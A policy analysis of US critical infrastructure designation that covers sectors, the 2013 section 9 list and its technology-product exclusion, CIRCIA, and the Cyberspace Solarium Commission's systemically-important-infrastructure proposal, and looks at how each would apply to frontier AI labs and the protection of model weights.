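# Systemically Important Critical Infrastructure and Frontier AI Labs

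## How the United States designates critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure is the American legal term for the systems a country cannot do without, such as power grids, water supply, payment networks and hospitals. Private companies own much of it, so one company's security decisions can put at risk people who have no say in them. Since the late 1990s the federal government has relied mostly on voluntary cooperation with these companies, which it groups into broad sectors. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress had created to develop a national cyber strategy, proposed that the government identify the small set of companies whose failure would harm the whole country and give them extra security duties and extra support. The commission called this set systemically important critical infrastructure. Congress considered the idea but did not enact it, and the executive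 branch later created a weaker version on its own.

A government that wants to protect frontier AI labs could declare AI a critical infrastructure sector or put the labs by name on a short list. Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, are valuable because anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, classifies weights as part of the field's core intellectual property in *The Invisible Backbone*, its case for a separate AI sector.

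### The statutory definition

Most federal policy uses a definition of critical infrastructure that Congress enacted in the weeks after the attacks of September 11, 2001, in the Critical Infrastructures Protection Act, part of the USA PATRIOT Act. The definition, now codified at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e), covers both physical and virtual systems and assets. The country must depend on them so heavily that their "incapacity or destruction" would be "debilitating" for national security, the economy, or public health or safety.

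The test depends only on the harm that would follow if an asset stopped working or ceased to exist, not on how likely an attack is or how well the owner guards the asset. A pipeline that shuts down passes easily. The wording fits much less well when a system does damage while running normally, or when a thief copies a secret and leaves the original in place. Stolen model weights are an awkward case because the lab still has its copy and the model still runs, so the thief has neither incapacitated nor destroyed anything.

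The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) traces the wording's emphasis on assets and consequences to counterterrorism worries when it was written, as policymakers were thinking about bombs and hijacked aircraft. President Clinton's 1998 directive was narrower, covering only systems "essential to the minimum operations of the economy and government".

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) struggled to turn the definition into an inventory. Its national database had 160 key assets in 2003. DHS then asked states and territories for nominations, and by 2006 the database held 77,069 entries, including petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear plants and dams. San Francisco had entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City had entered subway stations individually. In 2007 Congress ordered a separate classified list of assets whose loss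 would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. That list held 1,404 assets in May 2021, 88 of them in the top category. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, reported that CISA, the agency responsible for the list, and other users considered it of little use.

These inventories consist mostly of facilities, such as dams, that have a location and an obvious boundary. Even careful officials compiling a list of sites will tend to miss a company that sells the same software to thousands of hospitals, because it has no such location or boundary.

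### Sixteen sectors and their lead agencies

The more familiar part of the system is its division into sectors, which presidents have set by directive. National Security Memorandum 22 of April 2024 kept the existing sixteen. The Congressional Research Service lists the sectors and their lead agencies as follows.

| Lead agency | Sectors |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security | Chemical; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; emergency services; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste |
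| Homeland Security with the General Services Administration | Government facilities |
| Homeland Security with Transportation | Transportation systems |
| Defense | Defense industrial base |
| Energy | Energy |
| Treasury | Financial services |
| Agriculture | Food and agriculture |
| Health and Human Services | Health care and public health |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Water and wastewater systems |

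The official name for a lead agency is sector risk management agency, or SRMA. Congress wrote the SRMAs' responsibilities into law in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021. An SRMA helps the owners and operators in its sector identify threats, evaluate risks and respond to incidents, and it coordinates with state and local governments. An agency that also regulates companies in its sector typically keeps that work separate from its support role.

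It is doubtful that the agencies do this well. When GAO reviewed their work in 2023, SRMA officials said they had few or no dedicated resources for it and that, because companies took part voluntarily, it was hard to tell how secure a sector was. GAO found that only the Environmental Protection Agency had procedures to track whether its efforts had any effect.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which Congress created inside DHS in 2018, coordinates the work across all sixteen sectors. DHS leads or co-leads ten sectors, and CISA does the lead-agency work in eight or nine of them, depending on the count. CISA mainly offers companies free vulnerability scanning, threat reports, and site visits from regional advisers who suggest improvements. It has little power to compel companies to act. Its binding cybersecurity directives apply only to federal agencies, though it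 can subpoena internet providers to identify the owners of vulnerable systems so that it can warn them. It also enforced security standards at chemical plants until Congress let that program lapse in July 2023.

CISA has also been shrinking. In April, Montgomery (2026), a retired rear admiral speaking for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told a House subcommittee that 40 percent of positions in the agency's key mission areas were vacant. He said the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $707 million. Montgomery was arguing for a stronger CISA, but the vacancy figure comes from the agency's own assessment. Any plan that gives CISA a new sector or list of companies to look after has to account for the staff shortage.

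### What belonging to a sector involves

A company belongs to a sector mainly because of what it does. A utility that generates electricity is in the energy sector even if it has never spoken to the Department of Energy. The partnerships rely on companies to identify themselves, and the government has no general procedure for admitting a company or telling it that it has joined.

Sector boundaries are correspondingly vague. The information technology sector includes hardware manufacturers, software developers and service providers, so it seems to cover a company that trains and sells AI models. Data centers are harder to classify. Montgomery puts them partly in communications and partly in information technology. A legal analysis on Mondaq, a site that republishes law firms' articles, suggests information technology and critical manufacturing but concludes that the classification of data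 centers is unclear.

Companies in a critical infrastructure sector are invited to cooperate with the government. Each sector has had a council of companies and trade associations and a matching council of government agencies. Many also have an information sharing and analysis center, an industry body that passes warnings among its members. Companies that take part get threat information they could not collect themselves and can talk to officials who have no enforcement role. A 2002 law keeps confidential what they tell DHS in good faith about their vulnerabilities.

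The Congressional Research Service found little rigorous evidence on whether this leads companies to spend more on security than they otherwise would. It cites a 2011 study in which companies' own cost-benefit analyses had the strongest influence on their spending, and many owners believed that the government would, or should, cover the wider social costs of a terrorist attack on their facilities.

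Even the voluntary system is unsettled. In March 2025 DHS ended the arrangement that let the councils and agencies meet in private, exempt from the usual open-meeting rules for federal advisory bodies. According to Montgomery, industry leaders then canceled meetings and refused to share the findings of a cyber working group. DHS did not propose a new framework until July 2026, Geller (2026) reported in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*.

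Binding rules come instead from laws that give a particular agency power over a particular activity. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission enforces extensive safety and reporting requirements on reactors. Many of these requirements go back to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, long before there was a list of critical infrastructure sectors. The Secretary of Energy can order grid operators to take emergency measures during a declared grid emergency, under a statute with its own definition of critical electric infrastructure.

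Pipelines show how much depends on an agency's willingness to use such a power. The Transportation Security Administration had legal authority over pipeline operators for years but preferred to work with them on voluntary standards. After a ransomware attack on the Colonial Pipeline Company in 2021 disrupted gasoline supplies on the East Coast for nearly a week, the agency issued binding directives that required operators to report cybersecurity incidents, appoint a cybersecurity coordinator and hand over the results of risk assessments. Pipelines were already part of a critical infrastructure sector, but that status had imposed none of these duties.

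If the government designated AI a critical infrastructure sector, the designation alone would require very little of AI companies. The sector would get a lead agency and probably a council. Requirements to guard model weights or admit inspectors would need a separate legal basis.

### The incident-reporting law

One statute, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), does impose a general duty based on sector membership. It directed CISA to write a rule requiring companies in all sixteen sectors to report serious cyber incidents. Under the version CISA proposed in April 2024, a company would have 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believed one had occurred, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. CIRCIA sets no standard for preventing incidents.

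The proposed rule would cover any company in a critical infrastructure sector that exceeds the federal small-business threshold for its industry, and smaller companies that meet sector-specific criteria. In information technology, those criteria cover suppliers of IT services to the federal government and makers of critical software, among others. A large retailer would also be covered, because shops belong to the commercial facilities sector. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 entities, a figure that Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026) repeats. A frontier AI lab would very probably be covered as a large information technology company, with the same reporting duty as the retailer.

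The rule is not yet in force. CISA was due to publish it in October 2025 but postponed it to May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's client notice *CISA Delays Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Until May 2026* (2025). CISA missed that date and a later target of September 2026. It sent a final version to the White House for review on October 1, 2026, and the review was still open on November 11, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026). Companies had objected to the proposal's breadth and its overlap with other reporting rules, so the final text may cover fewer companies. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date.

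### From sectors to named companies

CISA also divides critical infrastructure by what the country needs done. Soon after its founding, it listed 55 national critical functions under four headings: connect, distribute, manage and supply. One of these functions is transport by pipeline. To study it, an analyst asks what has to work for the fuel to arrive. This includes the pipeline operator, the electricity that drives the pumps, and the software that schedules deliveries and sends out bills. The electricity and software suppliers belong to other sectors.

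A function counts as critical if its "disruption, corruption, or dysfunction" would be debilitating, whereas the statute refers to "incapacity or destruction." The difference matters for AI because corruption and dysfunction can describe a system that is still running but giving wrong results, which the statute's wording does not easily cover. However, the list of functions is a tool for analysis, and appearing in such an analysis gives a company no duties or rights.

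The functions do offer a way to see that a few companies matter far more than the rest. Data centers are the clearest example. Montgomery notes that three providers, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, hold 63 percent of the market, and that in October 2025 an internal fault in one region of Amazon's cloud service interrupted banks, airlines and telephone companies for part of a day. A sector puts Amazon in the same group as a small regional hosting firm, so the expectations for its members have to be manageable for the small firm. This is a large part of why those expectations are so low.

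In a company-level tier, officials instead choose individual companies by a stated test. The list is short enough that the government can write demanding duties for each company and give it scarce help, such as classified briefings or the time of its best analysts. But officials must defend their choices to companies that may not want the attention. The two arrangements can coexist, since a bank designated as systemically important remains in the financial services sector. The government had drawn up one short list of this kind well before the Solarium Commission met, under an executive order that President Obama signed in 2013.

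## The 2013 list of companies at greatest risk, and its exclusion of technology products

Executive Order 13636 was issued in February 2013, a few months after a cybersecurity bill stalled in the Senate. Most of the order deals with voluntary cooperation, such as faster sharing of threat warnings and an optional security framework for companies. Section 9, however, requires officials to identify specific infrastructure and contact its owners.

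### How a company gets onto the list

Section 9 of the White House's *Executive Order 13636* (2013) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 150 days to list the infrastructure where a cyber incident "could reasonably result in catastrophic regional or national effects" on public health or safety, the economy or national security.

An asset must first meet the 2001 statute's test, repeated in the order, that its loss would be debilitating. The Secretary then assesses how much harm a cyber incident involving it could do. That harm must be "catastrophic", a higher bar than "debilitating", which the drafters adopted late. Carlton Fields' *The White House is Finalizing an Executive Order on Cybersecurity* (2012), a law firm's note on a leaked draft, quotes a test that still required only a "debilitating impact". The final text is looser in one respect, since a regional catastrophe is enough.

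The order sets no threshold in deaths or dollars. The U.S. Senate's stalled *Cybersecurity Act of 2012* was more specific. It would have covered infrastructure whose compromise could interrupt life-sustaining services badly enough to cause mass casualties or evacuations, seriously disrupt a financial market, or severely degrade national security. Section 9 of the order leaves the threshold to the Secretary, who must apply "consistent, objective criteria" after consulting companies, states, outside experts and the sector-specific agencies (the older name for SRMAs). The Secretary reviews the list every year and sends it to the President.

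The Secretary confidentially notifies owners and operators that their infrastructure is on the list and must give them the basis for the decision. An owner who disagrees can submit information and ask for reconsideration. The department that made the decision also reviews the request, with no deadline to answer, and the order creates no right enforceable in court. These protections are weak, but listed companies had little need for them because listing imposed no duties.

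Keeping the list confidential presumably stops attackers from using it as a guide, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the department applies the criteria. Some members are known in general terms. Friedman (2022) reported in *Software group urges Congress to step back from proposal* that banking firms are part of the section 9 process.

### What listing brought

The clearest benefit of being listed was priority for security clearances. The Secretary was to speed up clearances for staff at critical infrastructure companies generally, starting with the section 9 companies. Other help in the order, including a program that shared classified threat data with eligible companies, was open to all sixteen sectors.

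Section 12 rules out any new regulatory power, so an agency that could not set security rules for a company before the order could not do so afterwards. But sector agencies reported to the President each year on how far listed companies were taking part in the voluntary framework program, and regulators had to consider the list when judging whether their existing cybersecurity rules were sufficient. A listed bank or power company might therefore have eventually faced tighter rules, while a listed company with no security regulator faced at most some pressure to volunteer. Techdirt's *Here We Go Again* (2012), a hostile commentary on a leaked draft, argued that declining a "voluntary" federal program would put a company in a very uncomfortable position, but the final order contains no penalty for declining.

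Four years after the first order, the government was still working out what support to offer the listed companies. In May 2017 President Trump's *Executive Order 13800* (2017) directed the Department of Homeland Security, working with the Defense Department, the FBI, the intelligence agencies and others, to identify the legal powers and capabilities that agencies could use to support these companies. Officials then had to ask the companies whether such support would help and what stood in its way. A report was due to the President within 180 days, with annual updates.

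The Department of Homeland Security's *Support to Critical Infrastructure at Greatest Risk ("Section 9 Report") Summary* (2018) is the public account of that review. Many of the powers and capabilities that agencies identified were ones they already used for ordinary cybersecurity problems. The department drew eight recommendations from its sessions with the companies, and several of them show how little had been built:

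- It proposed a program office to strengthen and coordinate support for the listed companies.
- It wanted better access to classified information, although priority for clearances had been the main specific benefit in 2013.
- It suggested exploring incentives for companies to take due care with their systems, which could include reporting incidents to the government.
- It proposed a more "functions-based approach" to choosing the companies.

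The other four concerned incident communication, information sharing across sectors, supply chain weaknesses and new technology. The summary gives no count of the listed companies and no example of one that avoided or recovered from an attack because of its status, so it is weak evidence that the list improved anyone's security. The functions-based idea lasted longest. It fits the Congressional Research Service's description of a wider move from protecting individual assets to protecting whole systems, and CISA's list of national critical functions followed soon afterwards.

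### The exclusion of technology products

Section 9 bars the Secretary from identifying "any commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services". *Summary of Executive Order on Improving Critical Infrastructure Cybersecurity* (2013), by the law firm Mintz, calls this the "IT carve-out". The order defines neither term and gives no reason for the exclusion.

The 2012 bill is the best guide to what the drafters probably had in mind. It defined a commercial information technology product as "a commercial item that organizes or communicates information electronically" and barred the government from listing a product solely because of its use in critical infrastructure. It also excluded from its definition of an "owner" any company that merely supplied a technology product or service to the infrastructure. These provisions would have held a power company responsible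 for its own plant while leaving alone the company that sold it an operating system. There is a reasonable case for that division, since the same operating system also runs in a dentist's office and the seller does not control how each customer sets it up.

Chemical Facility Security News (2012), a specialist blog, attributed the bill's limits to people who feared that regulating the internet would infringe the First Amendment.

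Industry lobbying probably mattered too, though how much is hard to establish. The February 2012 version of the bill already excluded commercial hardware and software (Mondaq, 2012). The draft order that leaked in November 2012 excluded only commercial products, and Techdirt noted that this could reassure technology companies worried about being listed. TNW's *Legislative options dead, a fresh draft of the executive order on cybersecurity* (2012) quoted The Hill, a Washington newspaper, as reporting that the edits in that draft came after White House officials had met technology trade associations and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. By February 2013 the exclusion also covered consumer services. This sequence is consistent with successful lobbying, but it does not show who asked for which words.

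The reasoning behind the exclusion is weakest where many critical companies depend on one supplier. If a widely used product has a hidden flaw, many well-run customers can be exposed on the same day, and none of them can repair it. In the SolarWinds attack, disclosed in December 2020, for example, intruders hid malicious code in a software company's routine updates, which its customers then installed.

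### How the exclusion would apply to an AI lab

A frontier AI lab sells some of what it builds and keeps some for its own use, so the exclusion of technology products would affect only some parts of the company.

A chatbot that the public uses through a website or an app is a consumer information technology service on any ordinary reading, so the Secretary could not list it, however many people relied on it. The classification of the version that a lab sells to businesses is less clear, but a subscription to a program that answers questions and drafts documents looks very much like a commercial information technology product.

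The hardest case is the model API, or application programming interface, through which another company's software sends requests to the lab's model and receives the output. A hospital's records system might use one to summarize doctors' notes. The customers are businesses, so the consumer half of the exclusion does not apply. Whether the commercial half applies depends on what "products" means. The order uses "products" for commercial technology and "services" for consumer technology, and a government lawyer could argue that the drafters chose the words deliberately, so a service sold to businesses could be listed. The lab's lawyer could point to the definition in the 2012 bill, which relied on the federal procurement term "commercial item" and so covered many services as well as goods. The government's reading fits the text better, since Congress never passed the bill and the order did not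 adopt its definition. But the order does not settle the point, and a cautious Secretary might choose not to list the API.

The exclusion does not cover a lab's internal systems, such as its training clusters, the storage that holds its model weights, and unreleased models that only its staff use. The lab does not sell these systems, so they are neither commercial products nor consumer services. The exclusion also applies to products and services rather than to the companies that make them, so in principle the Secretary could list a lab as the owner of its weight storage while leaving its chatbot off the list. The storage would still have to pass both stages of the section 9 test, and the theft of weights does not fit the first stage easily.

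Section 9's coverage therefore depends on the danger being considered. The exclusion does not prevent a listing based on the risk that a thief copies the weights, because the relevant systems are internal. It might well prevent one based on the risk that an attacker corrupts a model that thousands of businesses rely on, because the relevant system is then the API or the business product.

### The dispute over cloud providers

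Cloud providers posed the same problem before AI labs did. They rent out computing and storage, mostly to other organizations, and a failure harms the public through those customers. The text of section 9 does not clearly exclude them, because a cloud service rented to a bank is not a consumer service and not obviously a product. People in Washington nonetheless treated them as excluded.

In August 2019, after a data breach at the bank Capital One, two House Democrats, Katie Porter and Nydia Velázquez, wrote to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, the group of regulators that watches for threats to the whole financial system. According to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Lawmakers Urge Regulators to Treat Cloud Services as Players* (2019), they argued that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud had become essential to banking and should count as systemically important under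 financial law, as payment and settlement services do. The council did not have to act on the letter.

SolarWinds and other attacks through suppliers prompted lawmakers to reconsider the exclusion in 2022, when Jim Langevin, a House Democrat who had served on the Solarium Commission, was negotiating a bill to create a company-level tier. In April, a House Democratic aide told Nextgov that the negotiators were considering additions to the section 9 list (*Lawmakers Weighing Critical Infrastructure Designation for Major Cloud Service Providers*). The aide said major cloud providers might need to be added because their services "underpin so much of modern digital life".

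Langevin's text appeared in July as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which the House passed with the amendment that month. The designation criteria in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 117–54* (2022) do not name cloud providers and have no equivalent of the 2013 exclusion. The Secretary would have considered how a disruption at a company would affect national critical functions, and the company's "role and prominence within critical supply chains". A large cloud provider would have been an obvious candidate on either ground.

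Technology trade groups opposed the amendment, mostly without arguing about the cloud. Henry Young of BSA, a software trade group, told Friedman that "we don't need more categories" and that industry and government would do better to work together informally. In September the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and 17 other associations, including the Information Technology Industry Council, urged senators to reject the amendment in a letter that did not mention cloud services. One of their main arguments was that the government had been identifying systemically important entities since 2013 and that Congress would only duplicate the work.

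BSA and the banking associations both claimed that the amendment would be redundant. That argument has some force for banks, which were already part of the 2013 section 9 process and closely supervised. It is much weaker for technology companies, because that process excludes technology products. Nextgov's *Finance Sector Deals Latest Blow to Cyber Solarium Construct Teetering in NDAA* (2022) made this point at the time.

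Mark Montgomery, the Solarium Commission's former executive director, was especially annoyed with the banks. He told Nextgov that they were blocking protection for poorly regulated industries they relied on, including cloud providers. Existing financial rules would have counted as the standard for banks, he said, so the amendment would have added little to their obligations.

The banks objected more specifically that listed companies might have had to tell CISA which suppliers and technologies they depended on. An industry source told Friedman that such information, if it leaked, would be "a roadmap for someone to attack you". Montgomery replied that nobody stops paying taxes because the Internal Revenue Service might be hacked. The comparison is loose, since a stolen tax return does not help anyone break into a bank. A combined record of critical companies' suppliers would be valuable to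 a foreign intelligence service, but the government would need the same record to see how many of those companies depend on the same cloud provider.

The Senate Armed Services Committee left the amendment out of its version of the defense bill. In late September, Friedman (2022) reported in *Solarium leaders* that the amendment's supporters expected to revise it in response to industry criticism, but Congress did not enact it. Lawmakers had suggested that cloud providers might belong in the tier, but because the industry lobbied against having a tier at all, no official had to decide whether they did.

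## The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's proposal of 2020

Congress created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission in the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 to recommend a strategy for defending the country against serious cyberattacks and the laws needed to carry it out. The commission was named after Project Solarium, which President Eisenhower convened in 1953 to choose a strategy against the Soviet Union.

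Senator Angus King, an independent from Maine, and Representative Mike Gallagher, a Republican from Wisconsin, chaired the commission. Two other legislators, Ben Sasse and Jim Langevin, were among its fourteen members. Four members were serving officials, including the director of the FBI. They took part in the deliberations but, on legal advice, abstained from approving the final report. The other six were mostly former officials and academics, but one, Thomas Fanning, ran Southern Company, a large electric utility that would have been an obvious candidate for the commission's proposed tier of systemically important critical infrastructure.

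The Cyberspace Solarium Commission (2020) thought that adversaries attacked American networks because they suffered little for it. It wrote that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had all probed American critical infrastructure "with impunity". The commission wanted to make attacks less rewarding, in part by hardening the targets. Private companies own most of those targets, so the government could only support their defense, and it had too few experts to help them all. The commission therefore wanted to identify the companies that mattered most. In their letter, the chairmen said they did not want to burden business with "onerous and counterproductive regulations", which helps explain why the commission proposed an exchange rather than only rules.

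### Recommendation 5.1 and the draft bill

Recommendation 5.1 of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) asked Congress to write the concept of systemically important critical infrastructure (SICI) into law. Companies responsible for SICI would receive special government help and take on extra security and information-sharing duties. The commission regarded the section 9 list of 2013 as a useful start that provided neither the help nor the duties.

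The report recommended that the President issue an unclassified list of the designated companies but keep classified which systems had qualified each company for designation. Unlike the confidential section 9 list, a published list would let Congress and the public ask whether each company was meeting its duties. The report proposed a separate scheme for defense contractors, which already have their own relationship with the government.

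In July 2020 the commission's staff turned the recommendation into a bill, one of 54 in the commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020). Mark Montgomery, then the executive director, wrote in the cover letter that the commissioners had neither edited nor approved the drafts, but the commission's press release claimed that the drafts represented the commissioners' consensus. The report and the bill conflict on several points that matter to a company deciding whether to support the idea. Where they conflict, the report is the safer guide to what the commissioners agreed, though the bill better shows how the tier would have worked.

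The staff also seem to have started from the Senate's stalled 2012 cybersecurity bill. The draft's criteria closely follow that bill's, and its cross-references are to sections 102 to 107, although the draft has only fourteen sections.

### How the government would choose

Under the draft bill, the Secretary of Homeland Security would choose which entities count as systemically important, and nothing in it requires the Secretary or the President to publish the choices. The Secretary would assess cyber risk across all the critical infrastructure sectors within a year of the law's passage and every four years after that. The Secretary would then study individual sectors, starting with those at greatest risk, and consider what adversaries could do, how many people might die, how far the damage would spread to other infrastructure, and how well market forces were already pushing companies toward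 better security.

The Secretary would then have 18 months from the law's passage to set up a designation procedure, in consultation with owners and other agencies. The Secretary could designate something only if damage or unauthorized access to it "could reasonably result" in one of three kinds of harm:

- an interruption of life-sustaining services, such as water or medical care, that causes an extraordinary number of deaths or a mass evacuation with a prolonged absence
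- catastrophic economic damage, including serious disruption of a financial market, a transportation system, or critical technology services such as cloud computing
- severe degradation of military, intelligence or other national security capabilities

The draft gives no figure for any of these. This part of the test is broader than the general definition of critical infrastructure in one respect, since it counts unauthorized access as well as damage. Stealing information without breaking anything could therefore satisfy it. But anything designated would still have to be critical infrastructure, which the bill defines exactly as the 2001 statute does, in terms of "incapacity or destruction".

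Neither the report nor the bill estimated how many companies would qualify, and the bill has no cap. The proposal needs the number to be small because the help is scarce. The World Economic Forum (2022) added a legal reason, asking whether subsidies for many thousands of "critical" companies would be anti-competitive. But the list could become long, because the draft lets the Secretary designate a whole function as well as a facility, system or asset, and then notify the owner of each facility that the function covers. If the Secretary designated a function such as long-distance fuel transport, dozens of owners might join the tier at once.

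The choice to designate systems rather than companies was deliberate. Jhangiani and Kennis (2021) defended it in *Protecting the Critical of Critical* while working for the commission as an analyst and an intern. They argued that the section 9 process had come to focus on companies, probably because officials find companies easier to identify than systems, and they wanted the law to focus on what needed protecting. Under the draft, a power company's control center could have duties that its billing department did not. But the report's wording designates companies, and some later provisions of the bill refer to designated "entities," so it is unclear how well the distinction would have held.

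The draft also repeats much of the 2013 exclusion of technology products. The Secretary could not designate a commercial information technology product, including hardware and software, or the installation, repair and training services that support it. The Secretary also could not designate any technology product or service solely because critical infrastructure uses it. Yet the listed harms include the loss of cloud computing, which implies that a cloud provider's data centers or systems were meant to be eligible.

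Jhangiani and Kennis wrote that the proposal would end the section 9 exemption for technology companies, citing the SolarWinds attack as the reason. They also listed a fourth ground for designation, the widespread compromise of technologies across the cyber ecosystem. The July 2020 text contains neither provision, so they were probably describing a later version. Under the 2020 wording, a software company like SolarWinds would have had a good argument that its main product was exempt.

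### How an owner could object

Within 30 days of a designation, the Secretary would notify the owner and explain the reasons for the designation. The owner could ask the Secretary for a review and, if that failed, sue in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. This improves on the 2013 order, which did not provide for judicial review. But the owner would have to comply with every duty until it won its challenge, and the draft sets no deadline for the Secretary's review.

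An owner could also challenge a decision to remove its system from the tier. A company would do so only if it expected the benefits of designation to outweigh the burdens.

### The duties

The draft settles what kinds of duty an owner would have and leaves most of their content to the Secretary.

| Duty | What the draft provides | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Performance standards | The Secretary identifies or develops risk-based standards, with tiers that reflect a company's size, resources and security experience | The content of every standard, and any additions for particular sectors |
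| Security measures | The owner picks the measures that best meet the standards and tells the Secretary and its regulator what they are | The timing and detail of the notice |
| Plans | The owner keeps plans for continuing operations and responding to incidents | What the plans must contain |
| Incident reports | The owner reports "significant cyber incidents" affecting the designated infrastructure | What counts as significant, and the deadline |
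| Certification | The owner certifies in writing each year that it has effectively implemented measures that meet the standards | The evidence, and whether an outside auditor must check it |
| Inspection | The Secretary may assess selected systems, and the owner must give reasonable access | How often, and who does the work |

Owners would certify their own compliance under the draft, as companies would have under the "Security Certification" that the report called for. The safeguards against false or careless certificates would be the Secretary's power to inspect and civil penalties, whose size the draft leaves to the regulations. Only the government could enforce the duties, so customers could not sue a company for breaking them.

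An existing regulator would normally lead enforcement in its own field, in consultation with the Secretary. The Secretary could act alone against a company that had no security regulator, or when a regulator asked for help or failed to act. Jhangiani and Kennis gave the information technology sector as an example of one that would fall to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) for this reason. A company could be exempted from the standards and the annual certificate by showing that its system was already secure enough or that compliance would not make it much safer, and would have to show this again at least every three years.

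Recommendation 5.1 of the report would have required designated companies to join certain federal programs, such as those for sharing information and assessing national risk. The bill omits this duty, but it does require companies to report incidents, which was probably more valuable to the government.

The timetable also has a mistake. The Secretary would have to issue the regulations within one year, six months before the deadline for the procedure for deciding whom they bind. The draft sets no deadline for the performance standards, on which both the regulations and the certificates depend. The timetable would be easy to fix, but a company could not have worked out from the 2020 draft what it would have to do or when.

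### Help in a crisis

The report promised designated companies a process for requesting "expedited federal assistance" after an attack, with a timeline for the government's response. Under the bill, the Secretary would, on request, provide voluntary technical assistance with required security measures, emergency plans, and restoring infrastructure after destruction or serious disruption. But this help is "subject to the availability of resources", with no set response time and no priority for designated companies. The bill also directs the Secretary to rehearse response and restoration plans with owners, which would cost the government less and might do more good.

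The bill offered companies two further benefits that would have required little from any agency. It would have given its mandatory reports the same confidentiality as information that companies voluntarily give DHS, though the Secretary could still have used the reports for enforcement. It would also have overridden state laws that expressly require comparable cybersecurity practices for the designated infrastructure. Companies operating in many states would have valued this, but state officials might well have objected.

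### The liability shield, worked through

The most valuable benefit the proposal offered companies was protection from lawsuits. Suppose DHS has designated an electricity company's control center, and the company certifies its compliance in January. In June, hackers working for a foreign military cut power to a city for three days, and a frozen-food warehouse sues the company for its spoiled stock.

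Section 11 of the draft bill bars such a suit for damages "in any court" if the following conditions hold:

1. The attack relates to a cyber risk that DHS identified in its assessments.
2. The company has implemented security measures that satisfy the performance standards.
3. The company has submitted its annual certificate or holds an exemption from it.
4. The company was in "substantial compliance" with the relevant standards at the time of the attack.
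5. The attack directly caused the harm, with no additional or intervening act or omission by the company.

The first condition looks easy to meet here, since any competent study of the electricity sector would list remote intrusion into control systems. It is more worrying for a company hit by an unforeseen method, because DHS would repeat its assessments only every four years. Such a company could lose its protection when it was least able to defend itself. A court might avoid that result by reading "relates to" broadly.

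The company's January certificate satisfies the third condition but not necessarily the fourth. If an engineer switched off two-step login on one remote connection in April and the intruders came in that way, it would be unclear from the draft whether the company was still in substantial compliance in June. A judge would have to decide, probably after the warehouse's lawyers had gone through the company's records. The shield would then give the company a strong defense but spare it little of the expense of a lawsuit.

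If the company could have restored power in three days but took six because it had neglected its backups, the last condition would let the warehouse sue over the extra three days. Regulators could seek penalties in either case, because section 11 covers only damages.

Section 11 does not depend on who the attacker was, but the report limited the shield to attacks by a nation-state, a designated transnational criminal group or a terrorist organization. It also required good-faith compliance with every duty. To qualify, the electricity company would have needed to show that the intruders worked for a foreign state, and the best evidence might be classified. The report acknowledged, in its discussion of encryption, that identifying an attacker can be difficult and slow. Colonial Pipeline was attacked in 2021 by a ransomware group called DarkSide, and under the report's proposal the shield could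 have protected the company only if the government had designated that group.

The bill's rule is easier to apply, but the best argument for a liability shield supports only part of it. The commission had reasoned that a private company should not bear alone the cost of an attack by a foreign state, since defending the country is the government's job. That reasoning does not extend to an attack by an amateur hacker, yet the bill would protect a compliant company in both cases.

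Jhangiani and Kennis wrote that the shield would not cover gross or criminal negligence. The 2020 text has no such exception, although a grossly negligent company would often fail the compliance tests anyway. A company exempt from the standards could lose the shield for not following them, because its exemption satisfies the third condition but the second and fourth still require it to meet the standards. The drafters almost certainly did not intend this.

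The shield may also matter less than it first appears. A customer who sues for negligence has to show that the company was careless, and a company that met demanding federal standards would often win without the shield. The shield does add certainty, which lawyers and insurers would probably value. The people who lose out are those like the warehouse owner, because the draft bill offers no compensation to customers who lose the right to sue.

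### Intelligence support and Recommendation 5.1.1

Government agencies sometimes learn of a planned attack before the victim does, and companies cannot get such timely warnings elsewhere. Section 12 of the draft bill would have required the government to provide them. The Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the intelligence agencies, would identify the technologies and services that many critical companies depend on, since an adversary could use these to reach many victims at once. The director would match designated companies to those dependencies, ask the companies for information every two years, and redirect intelligence collection toward the gaps. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's staff evidently wanted intelligence tailored to particular companies, and general bulletins would not have met the bill's requirements.

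Within 30 days of discovering information that potentially indicated a threat, the director would have to pass it on. If the threat was imminent, the director would have to share the information "promptly". Jhangiani and Kennis described tighter limits of five days and 24 hours, which again suggests that they were describing a later draft. With the Secretary's agreement, the director could withhold a warning in the interest of national security, and would report the withheld warnings to Congress each year.

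Recommendation 5.1.1 explains why these promises would have been hard to keep. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission wrote there that the intelligence community lacked the resources to support the private sector fully, and that its policies suited cases in which the government itself was the defender. The recommendation therefore called for a six-month review of the obstacles. The review would have covered:

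- legal limits on collecting intelligence for the defense of private companies
- the worry that sharing a secret with one company unfairly favors it over its competitors
- the slow process of declassifying a warning so that someone without a clearance can read it
- whether the National Security Agency's Cybersecurity Directorate had enough money for the extra work
- the rules under which companies consent to government monitoring
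- whether the agency had enough authority to protect systems critical to national security

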